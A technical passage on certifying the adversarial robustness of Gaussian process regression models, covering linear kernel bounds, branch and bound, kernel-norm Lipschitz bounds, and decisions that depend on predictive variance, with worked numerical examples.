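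In this example, interval arithmetic gives the true minimum, 0.578, as its lower bound because the smallest value of k(x, 1) and the largest value of k(x, −1) both occur at x = 0.5. It therefore certifies δ = 0.318, slightly better than the 0.320 from the lines. Both methods give valid bounds, so a user can run both and keep the tighter bound on each side, which here gives [0.578, 0.933].

The lines give a much tighter range than interval arithmetic if the adversary can only increase the input, so that T = [1, 1.5]. The mean changes by at most 0.028 over this region. Interval arithmetic gives the range [0.775, 0.991], which proves δ-robustness only for δ ≥ 0.122. The lines give [0.867, 0.926], which proves it for δ = 0.03.

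Large weights make both methods less precise. If the line chosen for training point i differs from the kernel by at most gᵢ, the resulting function can differ from μ̄ by as much as Σᵢ |tᵢ|gᵢ. In the example, the absolute values of the weights sum to about 2, but the sum can be far larger when nearby observations disagree and the model assumes little noise. With observations of 0 and 1 at inputs 0.1 apart and a noise variance of 0.001, the weights are about −83 and 84, so an error of 0.01 in each kernel value could shift the bound by 1.67. Splitting T into smaller boxes reduces gᵢ, because φ then varies less within each box.

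### Which kernels qualify

Patanè and colleagues give decompositions for most kernels in common use. The table omits constant factors and absorbs scale parameters into θ.

| Kernel | Term of φ for one coordinate | ψ(φ) | Their U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | θ(x − x′)² | exp(−φ) | exact |
| Rational quadratic | θ(x − x′)² | (1 + φ)^(−α) | exact |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | θ(x − x′)² | (1 + √φ) exp(−√φ) | exact |
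| Periodic | θ sin²(p(x − x′)) | exp(−φ/2) | upper bound |
| Cosine factor in a stationary spectral kernel | w(x − x′) | cos φ | exact |

The first three kernels in the table have the same φ and therefore the same U. The cosine has infinitely many inflection points, but when T is compact, φ stays in a bounded interval that contains only finitely many of them.

For the periodic kernel, Patanè and colleagues maximise each training point's term separately and add the results. This overestimates the maximum when the terms peak at different inputs, although the error vanishes as T shrinks. This error is avoidable. Because sin²(z) = ½ − ½ cos(2z), the terms for one coordinate form a constant plus a weighted sum of cosines with the same frequency. That sum is a single cosine, so its maximum on an interval is easy to find exactly.

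Modellers often build kernels by adding or multiplying simpler ones. For a sum, one bounds the contribution of each component to the posterior mean and adds the bounds. For a product of two kernels k′ and k″ with lower bounds k′ᴸ and k″ᴸ over T, Patanè and colleagues use McCormick's inequalities, one of which is

k′k″ ≥ k′ᴸk″ + k″ᴸk′ − k′ᴸk″ᴸ.

If k′ᴸ and k″ᴸ are lower bounds on the kernels k′ and k″ over the region, then expanding (k′ − k′ᴸ)(k″ − k″ᴸ) ≥ 0 gives k′k″ ≥ k″ᴸk′ + k′ᴸk″ − k′ᴸk″ᴸ. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the two kernels plus a constant, so the rule for sums applies. This covers stationary spectral kernels, for example, which are sums of products of a bell-shaped factor and a cosine.

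Spectral kernels can approximate any covariance function as closely as one likes, as Patanè and colleagues note, citing Samo and Roberts. But a certificate for the approximation doesn't automatically apply to the original model. If one keeps the original weights and the approximate kernel is within ε of the original at every pair (x, xᵢ) with x in T, the two sums differ by at most ε Σᵢ |tᵢ| on T. Widening the bounds by this amount on each side makes them valid for the original mean.

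The method works less well when the kernel isn't smooth. The roughest half-integer Matérn kernel, with ν = 1/2, is exp(−|x − x′|) in one dimension. With φ = (x − x′)², this gives ψ(φ) = exp(−√φ), whose slope is infinite at φ = 0. The kernel therefore violates the condition on ψ whenever T contains a training input, though Patanè and colleagues present their decomposition for half-integer Matérn kernels without excluding this case. The chord and the midpoint tangent are still valid bounds because ψ is convex, but they are much looser. At a training input in the centre of a box with γ = 0.5, the tangent lies 0.174 below the kernel, compared with 0.002 for the squared exponential. Halving γ roughly halves that gap for the Matérn kernel and divides it by more than 15 for the squared exponential.

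A kernel whose value jumps when x reaches a training input causes a more serious problem. The two lines have to span the whole jump in every box that contains that input, so shrinking the box never closes the gap between them. The posterior mean may also be discontinuous, in which case it need not attain a minimum or maximum over T.

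## Tightening the bounds by splitting the region

For the two-observation model on T = [0.5, 1.5], bounds computed on a single box left tolerances between 0.318 and 0.320 undecided. Branch and bound, an optimisation method, closes such gaps by splitting T into smaller boxes, on which straight lines follow the kernel more closely. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* applied the method to class probabilities. Patanè and colleagues use the same scheme for regression, but bound the posterior mean instead of the probabilities.

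### The search for the maximum

The search keeps a list of boxes, which at the start contains only T, and a record of the highest value of μ̄ found so far. It then repeats four steps:

1. Compute an upper bound on μ̄ over each new box, and evaluate μ̄ at one point in the box.
2. Discard every box whose upper bound is below the record, because it can't contain the maximum.
3. Stop if the highest remaining upper bound exceeds the record by at most ε.
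4. Otherwise, halve the box with the highest upper bound along one coordinate and return to step 1 with the two halves.

Running the same search on −μ̄ gives the minimum. The search can use any point in the box for the evaluation, but a higher value lets it discard more boxes. A good candidate is the point where the upper bounding function peaks, which is already known from computing the bound.

On T = [0.5, 1.5], the upper parabola peaks at 0.933, at x = 1.29, where the mean itself is 0.918. Splitting T at 1 gives an upper bound of 0.914 on the left half and 0.926 on the right. The mean reaches 0.924 at x ≈ 1.2, so the left half cannot contain the maximum, and the recorded value of 0.918 is already enough to discard it. The excess of the upper bound over the true maximum falls from about 0.0095 to 0.0021. With ε = 0.01, the search stops here. With ε = 0.001, it needs three more splits:

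| Box | Upper bound | Mean at the point evaluated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1.5] | 0.9334 | 0.9185 | split |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.9144 | 0.8963 | discarded |
| [1, 1.5] | 0.9260 | 0.9236 | split |
| [1, 1.25] | 0.9258 | 0.9231 | split |
| [1.25, 1.5] | 0.9253 | 0.9223 | split |
| [1, 1.125] | 0.9211 | 0.9202 | discarded |
| [1.125, 1.25] | 0.9240 | 0.9239 | contains the maximum |
| [1.25, 1.375] | 0.9230 | 0.9223 | discarded |
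| [1.375, 1.5] | 0.9051 | 0.9045 | discarded |

The splits lower the bound unevenly, and the second reduces it only from 0.9260 to 0.9258. The tangent for the training input at −1 touches the kernel at x = 1.26 on [1, 1.5] and at x = 1.13 on [1, 1.25], which is no closer to the peak at 1.20.

A smaller box can have a looser bound than a larger box that contains it. The lines give an upper bound of 0.929 for [0, 2] but 0.933 for [0.5, 1.5], because the midpoint tangent happens to touch the kernel near the peak. Patanè and colleagues therefore let both halves of a split box inherit its bounds, and an implementation should keep the inherited bound whenever the new one is worse.

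### Stopping early

The bounds are valid after every step. The boxes in the list and the discarded boxes together cover T, and the discarded boxes cannot contain the maximum. The highest upper bound in the list is therefore an upper bound for all of T, and the record is a lower bound on the maximum because μ̄ attains it at an actual input. A user can therefore stop the search early and still have a valid certificate, although it may be looser than necessary.

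To decide whether the model is δ-robust for a particular δ, the search can often stop before it has located the extremes to within ε. The model is proved robust once the bounds on every box are within δ of μ̄(x*), and proved not robust once the search finds an input where the mean differs from μ̄(x*) by more than δ. For δ = 0.319 in the example, the lower bound has to reach 0.8963 − 0.319 = 0.5773. The lower bound on T is 0.5764, and splitting at 1 does not improve it, because the range of φ for the training input at 1 is the same on [0.5, 1] as on T. Further splits at 0.75 and 0.625 raise the lower bound to 0.5772 and then 0.5779, which proves that the model is δ-robust.

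If δ is exactly the largest change that the adversary can cause, the search would never end in this example, because the midpoint tangent stays slightly below the kernel at x = 0.5 however small the box is. A positive tolerance ε prevents this. With one output, computing both extremes to within ε gives a certificate at most ε above the true threshold, although the width of the range can be too large by up to 2ε.

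In the published description by Patanè and colleagues, the algorithm removes a box from the list once its two bounds differ by at most ε, then takes the overall bound from the boxes still in the list. Taken literally, this procedure can miss the maximum, so an implementation has to keep the bounds of removed boxes in the comparison. With ε = 0.005, for example, the search as described would remove [1, 1.5], whose bounds differ by 0.0024, and eventually report 0.914 as an upper bound on a maximum of 0.924.

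### Why the search ends

Patanè and colleagues prove that the search finishes in finitely many steps by checking two standard conditions. The first, consistency, requires valid upper and lower bounds on every sub-box of T, which the construction with lines provides. The second, uniform convergence, requires that for every ε > 0 there is a size r such that the bounds differ by at most ε on every box in T of diameter r or less. Such a box needs no further splitting, and repeated halving produces only finitely many boxes of diameter greater than r.

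Uniform convergence follows from the smoothness of the kernel. As x ranges over a box, φ varies over an interval of some width w. By the mean value theorem, a chord or tangent differs from ψ on that interval by at most w times the variation in the slope of ψ. Both factors shrink with the box. Because T is compact, φ stays in a bounded interval. The slope of ψ is continuous, and therefore uniformly continuous on that interval, so the same r works everywhere. The posterior mean is a sum of n kernel values with fixed weights, so its bounding functions converge too. For the squared exponential kernel, U adds no error. Since μ̄ is continuous, its value at the evaluated point approaches its maximum over the box as the box shrinks.

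The bounds also converge faster for smoother kernels. For the squared exponential kernel with prior variance 1, each line differs from the kernel by at most w²/8. Halving every side of a box roughly halves w, which divides this error by about four. For the roughest Matérn kernel, the error near a training input only halves, so that kernel needs many more boxes.

The proof assumes that boxes shrink in every direction. Patanè and colleagues choose the coordinate to split at random, so one side could stay uncut forever, though with probability zero. Always splitting the longest side rules this out.

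### The number of boxes

Bounding the mean over one box takes little computation, much less than bounding the variance, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs that the adversary can change. Halving each side of a 16-dimensional box once, as for the water-quality model, produces 65,536 boxes. Bounding one extreme of the mean requires about 8,500 multiplications per box, or roughly 560 million in total, which takes seconds. Halving each side twice produces 4.3 billion boxes and requires about 37 trillion multiplications.

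The search discards many of these boxes without splitting them, but those near a smooth peak are hard to eliminate. Near an interior peak, the mean falls in proportion to the square of the distance from the peak, and the error of the lines shrinks in proportion to the square of the box size. Each halving therefore improves the bounds just enough to keep the number of surviving boxes about the same. In the table, one box of width 0.5 survives, then two of width 0.25, then one of width 0.125. If the surviving boxes form a block two boxes wide in each of 16 dimensions, every level has 65,536 of them. The search is much easier when the extreme lies at a corner of T and the mean changes steadily away from it, which is common when T is small compared with the length-scale.

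One remedy is to let only some inputs vary. For their image classifiers, Patanè and colleagues reduced each image to 14 × 14 pixels and perturbed only the pixels that a feature detector selected, ten in the illustrated examples. Halving ten sides gives 1,024 boxes, while halving all 196 would give about 10⁵⁹. But the guarantee then doesn't cover an attacker who can change any other pixel. For a spam filter, they cut the number of inputs from 57 to 11 before training and let all 11 vary. That guarantee covers every input the model uses, but the model loses whatever information the discarded inputs carried.

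Sparse approximations reduce the computation per box by summarising the training data with a smaller set of inducing points, so the lines are needed only for those points. Patanè and colleagues used 100 to 500 inducing points for up to 7,500 training points. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with dimension. The certificate also applies only to the sparse model, so deploying the full model requires an additional bound on the difference between the two means.

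A larger ε can greatly reduce the number of boxes needed in many dimensions. When the error shrinks with the square of the box size, making ε ten times larger allows sides about 3.2 times as long. With 16 inputs, that can reduce the worst-case number of boxes by a factor of 10⁸. Patanè and colleagues generally use ε = 0.01, which is adequate for a tolerance of 0.2 but too coarse for one of 0.02.

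### Newer solvers

Engineers face the same optimisation problem when they fit a GP to experiments and look for the operating conditions with the best predicted result. General-purpose global solvers often treat each kernel value as an additional variable. In *Global optimization of Gaussian processes*, Schweidtmann, Bongartz and colleagues (2020) split only the input space and compute the bounds through the GP formula. For a test function with two inputs and 250 training points, this leaves 2 variables instead of 506, and their solver MAiNGO ran 778 times faster. Its running time grew almost linearly with the number of training points, while the larger formulation's grew almost cubically.

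Another approach is to replace the kernel with a piecewise-linear approximation, as *Global Optimization of Gaussian Process Acquisition Functions Using a Piecewise-Linear Kernel Approximation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does. The optimum is global only for the approximate model, so its bounds must be widened to hold for the original model, as with spectral kernel approximations.

Tang, Kudva and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Spatial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization*, keep the exact mean and use detailed bounds only for the training points that matter in each box. Their method, PALM-Mean, multiplies the absolute weight of each training point by the largest value of its kernel over the box. If the product is at least 0.01, the method encloses the kernel between piecewise-linear functions, with six segments in the main experiments. Otherwise it uses only the kernel's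 smallest and largest values over the box, which follow from the farthest and nearest distances between the training point and the box. For example, a training point four length-scales from the box has a squared exponential kernel value of at most 0.0003, so it gets piecewise-linear bounds only if its absolute weight is about 30 or more.

Tang and colleagues get the tighter bounds by using the commercial solver Gurobi to solve a small but non-convex optimisation problem in every box. They tested the method on a chemical reaction model with 78 training points and a 3D-printing model with 100, both with four inputs. They compared it with MAiNGO and two general-purpose solvers, SCIP and BARON, with time limits of 600 seconds for the reaction model and 3,600 seconds for the printing model.

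| Solver | Reaction: boxes | Seconds | Final gap | Printing: boxes | Seconds | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALM-Mean, 16 cores | 110 | 15.4 | 0.10 | 4,423 | 1,074 | 0.10 |
| PALM-Mean, 1 core | 110 | 33.5 | 0.10 | 3,163 | 3,600 | 0.19 |
| SCIP | 66,222 | 106.9 | 0.10 | 523,427 | 1,735 | 0.10 |
| MAiNGO | 609,292 | 600 | 3.52 | 945,300 | 3,600 | 6.64 |
| BARON | 45,861 | 600 | 21.81 | 69,958 | 3,600 | 23.15 |

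PALM-Mean needs far fewer boxes, but on one core it took about 0.3 seconds per box in the reaction problem, nearly 200 times as long as SCIP. The other solvers ran on a single core, and when PALM-Mean was also limited to one core, it did not finish the printing problem, whereas SCIP did. PALM-Mean's advantage is clearer with more data. On a test function with two inputs, single-core PALM-Mean solved every instance with up to 1,500 training points within 600 seconds, while SCIP's success rate dropped sharply between 1,000 and 1,500 points. With six inputs and 16 cores, PALM-Mean solved nearly all instances with up to 500 training points and a large majority with 600.

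These results don't carry over directly to robustness certificates. The solvers could stop at a gap of 0.1, which is ten times the usual ε of Patanè and colleagues and about 7% of the optimal value in the reaction problem. But the solvers searched the whole range of operating conditions, and a small box around one test input should be easier. PALM-Mean also requires a kernel that depends only on distance and never increases with it, which excludes the periodic and spectral kernels that Patanè and colleagues can handle. Tang and colleagues did not compare it with the faster line-based bounds, so it is unclear whether it is better to bound a few boxes slowly or many quickly when certifying robustness. Their largest test problems had ten inputs, fewer than the 16 of the water-quality model.

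## Cheaper bounds from the smoothness of the fitted function

Branch and bound can need exponentially many boxes as the number of perturbed inputs grows. But a smooth function can't change much over a short distance, and for a GP, a single formula bounds that change using the kernel and the weights tᵢ. The formula needs no search, but its bound is looser. In the two-observation model at x* = 1 with γ = 0.5, it gives a bound of 0.661, compared with 0.320 for the straight-line certificate.

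### The kernel norm

Write k(·, x) for the kernel as a function of its first input. The kernel defines an inner product between weighted sums of such functions. For f = Σᵢ aᵢk(·, xᵢ) and g = Σⱼ bⱼk(·, zⱼ),

⟨f, g⟩ₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼk(xᵢ, zⱼ).

The kernel norm of f is ‖f‖ₖ = √⟨f, f⟩ₖ. The posterior mean is a sum of this kind with weights tᵢ, so

‖μ̄‖ₖ² = tᵀKt.

If g is the single function k(·, x), the inner product reduces to Σᵢ aᵢk(xᵢ, x), which is f(x). Evaluating a function at x is therefore the same as taking its inner product with k(·, x), and

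μ̄(x) − μ̄(x′) = ⟨μ̄, k(·, x) − k(·, x′)⟩ₖ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two norms. Expanding the squared norm of k(·, x) − k(·, x′) then gives

|μ̄(x) − μ̄(x′)| ≤ ‖μ̄‖ₖ √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

Fiedler (2023) gives this proof in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* and describes the result as folklore. The square root is the kernel distance between x and x′, and also the standard deviation of f(x) − f(x′) under the prior. The bound therefore multiplies the typical size of this difference under the prior by a number that depends on the data. The bound requires no assumption about the true function, because μ̄ is a finite sum of kernel functions and always has a finite norm.

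In the two-observation model, ‖μ̄‖ₖ² = 2 × 1.0366² × (1 − 0.1353) = 1.858, so ‖μ̄‖ₖ = 1.363. The kernel distance between inputs 0.5 apart is √(2 − 2exp(−0.125)) = 0.485. A shift of 0.5 can therefore move the mean by at most 1.363 × 0.485 = 0.661.

Since (K + σ²I)t = y, the squared norm equals tᵀy − σ²tᵀt, which takes about 2n multiplications to compute once the weights t are known.

### The Lipschitz constant

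A Lipschitz constant of a function is a number L such that the function never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. For a squared exponential kernel with prior variance s² and length-scale ℓ, the kernel distance at separation r is s√(2 − 2exp(−r²/2ℓ²)). Because 1 − exp(−u) ≤ u, this is at most sr/ℓ, so

L = s‖μ̄‖ₖ/ℓ

is a Lipschitz constant of the posterior mean. The table varies the two-observation model, with s = 1 throughout.

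| Model | ‖μ̄‖ₖ | Lipschitz constant | True steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.363 | 1.363 | 1.257 |
| Observations −2 and 2 | 2.726 | 2.726 | 2.515 |
| Noise variance 1 | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.651 |
| Length-scale 3 | 2.110 | 0.703 | 0.702 |
| Length-scale 0.3 | 1.286 | 4.285 | 1.838 |

Doubling the observed values y doubles the norm ‖μ̄‖ₖ, and assuming more noise reduces it. For any kernel, the norm is at most ‖y‖/(2σ). This is because the squared norm is a weighted sum of the squared components of y along the eigenvectors of K. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has weight λ/(λ + σ²)², which is never more than 1/(4σ²).

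A longer length-scale makes it harder for the curve to fit different values at nearby inputs, which raises the norm here from 1.363 to 2.110, but the Lipschitz constant still falls because the norm is divided by ℓ. Conflicting observations at nearby inputs raise the norm much more. In the earlier example with observations of 0 and 1 at inputs 0.1 apart, the norm is 8.36, and the resulting Lipschitz constant is within 1% of the steepest slope.

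Tuning the kernel by marginal likelihood already penalises large norms to some extent. *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* (2026) shows that, for noise-free data, the squared norm appears as the data-fit term in the marginal likelihood. Tuning trades this term off against another that depends only on the kernel matrix, so it doesn't guarantee a small norm.

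Rough kernels may not give a Lipschitz constant this way. For the roughest Matérn kernel, exp(−|x − x′|), the kernel distance at a small separation r is about √(2r), so shrinking the perturbation by a factor of 100 shrinks the bound only by a factor of 10. Fiedler proves that, in general, a Lipschitz kernel guarantees only this square-root rate.

### Why the bound is loose at a particular input

The norm bound depends only on the size of the shift, not on where it starts. In the two-observation model, the posterior mean is steepest at x = 0, and moving from −0.25 to 0.25 changes it by 0.616, close to the bound of 0.661 for a shift of 0.5. Moving from −1 to 1 changes it by 1.793, which is exactly the bound for a shift of 2, because μ̄ is a multiple of k(·, 1) − k(·, −1). At x* = 1, however, the mean is nearly flat, and a shift of 0.5 changes it by at most 0.318.

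Distant data also loosen the bound. If a model has m well-separated bumps of equal height, its norm is √m times that of a single bump, but its steepest slope is the same. This partly explains the large gap at length-scale 0.3, where the two bumps no longer overlap. With hundreds of training points spread over a wide region, the bound could be many times too large everywhere.

Using the slope at x* corrects some of this. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz argument to the second derivative shows that |μ̄″| ≤ √3 s‖μ̄‖ₖ/ℓ² for the squared exponential kernel in one dimension. By Taylor's theorem, a shift of at most γ then changes the mean by no more than

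|μ̄′(x*)|γ + ½√3 s‖μ̄‖ₖγ²/ℓ².

At x* = 1 the slope is 0.281, which gives the following bounds.

| γ | True largest change | Norm bound | Slope and curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.136 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 0.116 | 0.338 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 1.209 | 1.461 |

For small perturbations the slope makes a great difference. For large ones the curvature term takes over, and the plain norm bound is better.

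### The bounds of Lederer and colleagues

Control engineers have derived similar bounds for a different purpose. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, start from the steepest slope of the kernel itself, Lₖ, over the region of interest. Each kernel value k(x, xᵢ) changes by at most Lₖ times the distance moved. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the vector of weights and the vector of changes gives the Lipschitz constant

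Lₖ √n ‖(K + σ²I)⁻¹y‖ = Lₖ √n ‖t‖.

For the two-observation model, Lₖ = 0.607 and this constant is 1.257. It equals the steepest slope of the mean, because the two weights have the same size and both bumps are steepest at x = 0. A shift of 0.5 can therefore move the mean by at most 0.629, which is slightly tighter than the norm bound.

The constant from Lederer and colleagues can be much larger than the one from the kernel norm when large weights of opposite sign nearly cancel, because only the norm accounts for the cancellation. For the observations of 0 and 1 at inputs 0.1 apart, their constant is about 101 and the norm constant is 8.36. For the squared exponential kernel, the norm constant is never more than 1.65 times theirs, provided the region contains inputs one length-scale apart. For the roughest Matérn kernel, though, only their bound shrinks in proportion to the perturbation.

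Lederer and colleagues show that their bound on the Lipschitz constant grows at most in proportion to n. This growth matters little to them because they use the constant to bound the model's error over a whole region from its error on an imaginary grid. They can make the grid as fine as they like, with a spacing of 10⁻⁸ in their simulations, so even a loose constant adds almost nothing to the error bound. In adversarial robustness, however, the attacker determines the size of the shift, so overestimating the constant tenfold makes the certificate ten times too large.

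Their 2019 paper also bounds the change in the posterior standard deviation between inputs a distance τ apart:

|σ̄(x) − σ̄(x′)| ≤ √(2τLₖ(1 + n‖(K + σ²I)⁻¹‖ max k)).

For a shift of 0.5 in the example, this bound is 1.365, which is useless because σ̄ always lies between 0 and 1. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2023), in *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors*, removed the dependence on the data and reduced the bound to √(2Lₖτ), or 0.779 here. For kernels that depend only on x − x′, they obtained a bound that is proportional to τ and equals 0.5 here. The kernel distance itself gives a bound of 0.485. The true increase in σ̄ from x = 1 to x = 1.5 is 0.235.

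The kernel distance is a bound because the standard deviations of two random variables differ by at most the standard deviation of their difference. Observing data can't raise the standard deviation of f(x) − f(x′) above its prior value, which is the kernel distance.

*Enhancing Trust-Region Bayesian Optimization via Newton Methods* (2025) restates both 2019 bounds without change. Other recent work uses constants that hold with high probability. *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression Under Self-Induced Boltzmann Weights* (2026) quotes a result by Takeno and colleagues that, with probability at least 1 − p, the error f − μ̄ has Lipschitz constant b√log(4ad/p), where d is the number of inputs and a and b depend only on the kernel. Unlike the 2019 bound, this constant doesn't grow with the number of observations. *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) also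 uses a high-probability constant for the mean. Such results are useful before the data arrive. Once a model has been fitted, its weights are known, and the bounds computed from them hold with certainty.

### Attacks that change a few inputs by any amount

An attacker who controls one sensor may be able to make it report any value in its range. A box with a small γ doesn't describe this attack. Smith and colleagues instead limit how many inputs the attacker changes and let each changed input take any value in its range.

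The method first bounds the effect of changing one input. The squared exponential kernel is a product of one factor per input, so changing one input alters only one factor of each kernel value. For each training point, the method computes the largest contribution this change could make. These contributions add up to a weighted sum of Gaussian functions of the remaining inputs, and the maximum of that sum bounds the effect of the change from any starting point in the domain.

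To bound the height of that sum, Smith and colleagues evaluate it on a grid with spacing h. The true peak may lie between grid points, so they divide the largest value found by exp(−h²q/8ℓ²), where q is the number of remaining inputs. This step works only if the weights are positive, so they pair each negative bump with a positive one and replace both with a single bump at least as high as their sum. When q is large, they project the bump centres onto a few principal components. Projection can only bring points closer together, so it can raise the sum but never lower it, and the bound stays valid.

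Adding up the worst case for every training point can overestimate how much the mean changes, because these cases occur at different values of the changed input. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with four bumps in a row that hardly overlap. The mean can rise by about 1, but the bound is 4. Cutting the input's range into three slices and treating each combination of starting and finishing slice separately gives a bound of about 1.5 for a path from the first slice to the last. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of slices. On a credit data set, going from 1 slice to 100 reduced the bound for the most influential input from 2.48 to 1.88 and raised the running time from 49 to 335 seconds.

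To bound the effect of changing several inputs, the method adds the largest single-input bounds. This is valid because each bound holds regardless of how the other inputs have already changed. With 100 slices on the credit data, the bound for two inputs is 3.68.

Smith and colleagues designed the method for classifiers, but it needs little change for regression. They approximate the classification problem as GP regression on a latent function, then bound that function's posterior mean. For an ordinary regression model, the method uses the model's own weights tᵢ, and δ replaces the threshold for a confident misclassification. If the two largest single-input bounds sum to at most δ, no change to any two inputs can move the prediction by more than δ in one direction. Running the method again with the observations negated covers the other direction.

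The available tests of tightness are encouraging for small models. On synthetic data with eight inputs and 50 training points, the bound for changing one input was 0.220, and a brute-force search found a change of 0.144. In the 2019 preprint, the bound for changing two of three inputs was 3.94, and the largest change in a million random trials was 3.49.

On the credit data, the single-input bound weakened from 1.88 with four inducing points to 70.77 with ten. Smith and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to the classifier itself, because random trials also found confident misclassifications after a single input was changed. But those trials only had to exceed a threshold of 1.33, so they don't show that 70.77 is close to the true maximum. In regression the size of the change in the prediction matters, so a loose bound would be a serious weakness.

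### Choosing between a formula and a search

The kernel norm needs only one calculation per output and then applies to every test input. For the water-quality model, that means 14 norms instead of 28 searches for each test input. The number of input variables affects the bound only through the kernel distance to a corner of the box. With 16 input variables, a length-scale of 1 and γ = 0.1, this distance is 0.392, about four times that for a single variable.

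If the norm bound is below δ, no search is necessary. In the example, this bound proves δ-robustness at every input for γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.7, but proving robustness at x* = 1 with a tolerance of 0.35 requires the straight lines. A user can compute the norm first, then try the slope at x*, and run the search only on the test inputs that remain undecided.

Replacing the straight lines with a Lipschitz constant inside branch and bound is less attractive, because the Lipschitz error shrinks only in proportion to the width of a box, while the error of the lines shrinks with the square of the width. With d inputs and the Lipschitz bound, each halving of the box width near a smooth peak would multiply the number of boxes that can't be ruled out by about 2^(d/2), which is 256 for 16 inputs.

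If an attacker can change only a few inputs, one can also search around a single test point. An attacker who can change any two of 16 inputs has 120 pairs to choose from, and each pair requires only a two-dimensional search. Smith and colleagues used 475 pixels for handwritten digits, which gives about 17.7 million combinations of three pixels. Their method avoids this enumeration and covers all test points at once. They used it to prove that an attacker must change at least three pixels in those images to turn one confident classification into the opposite one, and their best attack needed five.

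## Decisions that depend on the predictive variance

Bounds on the posterior mean don't account for changes that affect only the uncertainty. Suppose both observations in the two-observation model are 0 instead of −1 and 1. Both weights are then 0, so the posterior mean is 0 at every input and the model is δ-robust with δ = 0 in every region. The posterior standard deviation doesn't depend on the observed values, so it still rises from 0.30 at x = 1 to 0.99 at x = 3.

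| Input x | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | 95% quantile of a new measurement | Probability of a measurement above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.718 | 1.1% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.025 | 5.4% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.436 | 12.6% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.712 | 16.8% |

A new measurement falls below its 95% quantile with 95% probability. If an adversary moves the input from 1 to 3, this quantile more than doubles while the mean stays the same. Whether this does harm depends on the user's loss function.

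### Losses that shift the decision away from the mean

Suppose an operator has to reserve capacity a before learning the demand y. Each unit of shortage costs 19 and each unit of unused capacity costs 1. Reserving slightly more saves 19 per unit if demand exceeds a and costs 1 per unit otherwise, so the expected loss is smallest when 19 × P(y > a) = P(y ≤ a), which means P(y ≤ a) = 0.95. With general costs c₁ for shortage and c₂ for excess, the best action is the quantile at level c₁/(c₁ + c₂). For a GP with predictive standard deviation s(x) = √(σ̄²(x) + σ²), this quantile is

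ŷ(x) = μ̄(x) + z s(x),

where z is the standard Gaussian quantile at the same level. Equal costs give z = 0 and the mean. The operator's costs give z = 1.645.

LINEX loss is asymmetric in a different way. It grows exponentially for errors in one direction and roughly linearly in the other:

L(y, a) = exp(α(a − y)) − α(a − y) − 1.

With α > 0, overestimates cost more. The expectation of exp(α(a − y)) under the predictive distribution is exp(α(a − μ̄) + α²s²/2), and setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

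ŷ(x) = μ̄(x) − α s²(x)/2.

The blog post *prelude to mind blowing result* (2014) gives the intuition for both results. The best forecast is biased to make errors in the direction with the greater loss less likely.

The predictive mean can be optimal even when the loss is asymmetric. This is true, for example, of the Bregman loss with φ(y) = eʸ, which equals eᵃ times the LINEX loss with α = −1. The factor eᵃ changes the relative losses of different actions, which moves the optimum back to the mean. A user therefore has to work out the optimal action from the whole loss function, not just from which errors it penalizes more.

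If s were the same at every input, both corrections would be constants, and the decision would move exactly as far as the mean. A certificate for the mean would then cover every quantile. But the predictive variance of a GP grows with distance from the data, so the correction moves too. With the original observations of −1 and 1, x* = 1 and T = [0.5, 1.5], four users of the same model face different risks:

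| Decision | At x = 0.5 | At x* = 1 | At x = 1.5 | Smallest δ over T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.578 | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.318 |
| 95% quantile | 1.550 | 1.615 | 1.894 | 0.279 |
| 5% quantile | −0.393 | 0.178 | −0.155 | 0.571 |
| LINEX with α = 2 | 0.229 | 0.706 | 0.481 | 0.476 |

At x = 1.5, the mean has fallen by 0.027 and the 95% quantile has risen by 0.279. At x = 0.5, the mean has fallen by 0.318, but the larger standard deviation offsets most of this, so the quantile falls by only 0.065. The 95% quantile is therefore slightly more robust than the mean over this region, and an adversary who wants to change it as much as possible has to increase the input rather than decrease it. The falling mean and the growing standard deviation both lower the 5% quantile. If the adversary can only increase the input, so that T = [1, 1.5], the smallest δ is 0.028 for the mean and ten times as large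 for the 95% quantile.

If the true input is 1.5 and an adversary submits 1, the operator reserves 1.615 instead of the 1.894 needed, and the probability of a shortage rises from 5% to 11.6%. In the model with zero observations, submitting 1 when the true input is 3 raises that probability to 24.5%.

### How far squared error justifies the mean

The mean-only definition suits a user with squared loss, whose added expected loss depends only on the change in the mean. A definition that also required a stable variance would reject models that do this user no harm. Patanè and colleagues start from a general definition that allows any loss, so it also covers the operator once ŷ is the quantile. Only their regression definition assumes that the decision is the mean.

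The defence assumes that the user must act on a single number. Suppose the user can instead hand a case to an expert at a fixed loss of 0.3. The expected squared loss of acting on the mean is s², so the user should act only where s² is below 0.3. The user therefore acts at x = 1, where s² is 0.191, and hands the case over at x = 1.5, where s² is 0.388. The decision has changed even though the loss is still squared error and the mean has hardly moved.

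An attack in the opposite direction is more dangerous for such a user. If the true input is 1.5 and the adversary submits 1, the predictive variance is low enough for the user to act, even though the variance at 1.5 is too high.

Alarms also depend on the variance. Suppose a controller closes a valve when the probability of a pressure above 1.5 exceeds 10%. That probability is

P(y > 1.5) = Φ((μ̄(x) − 1.5)/s(x)),

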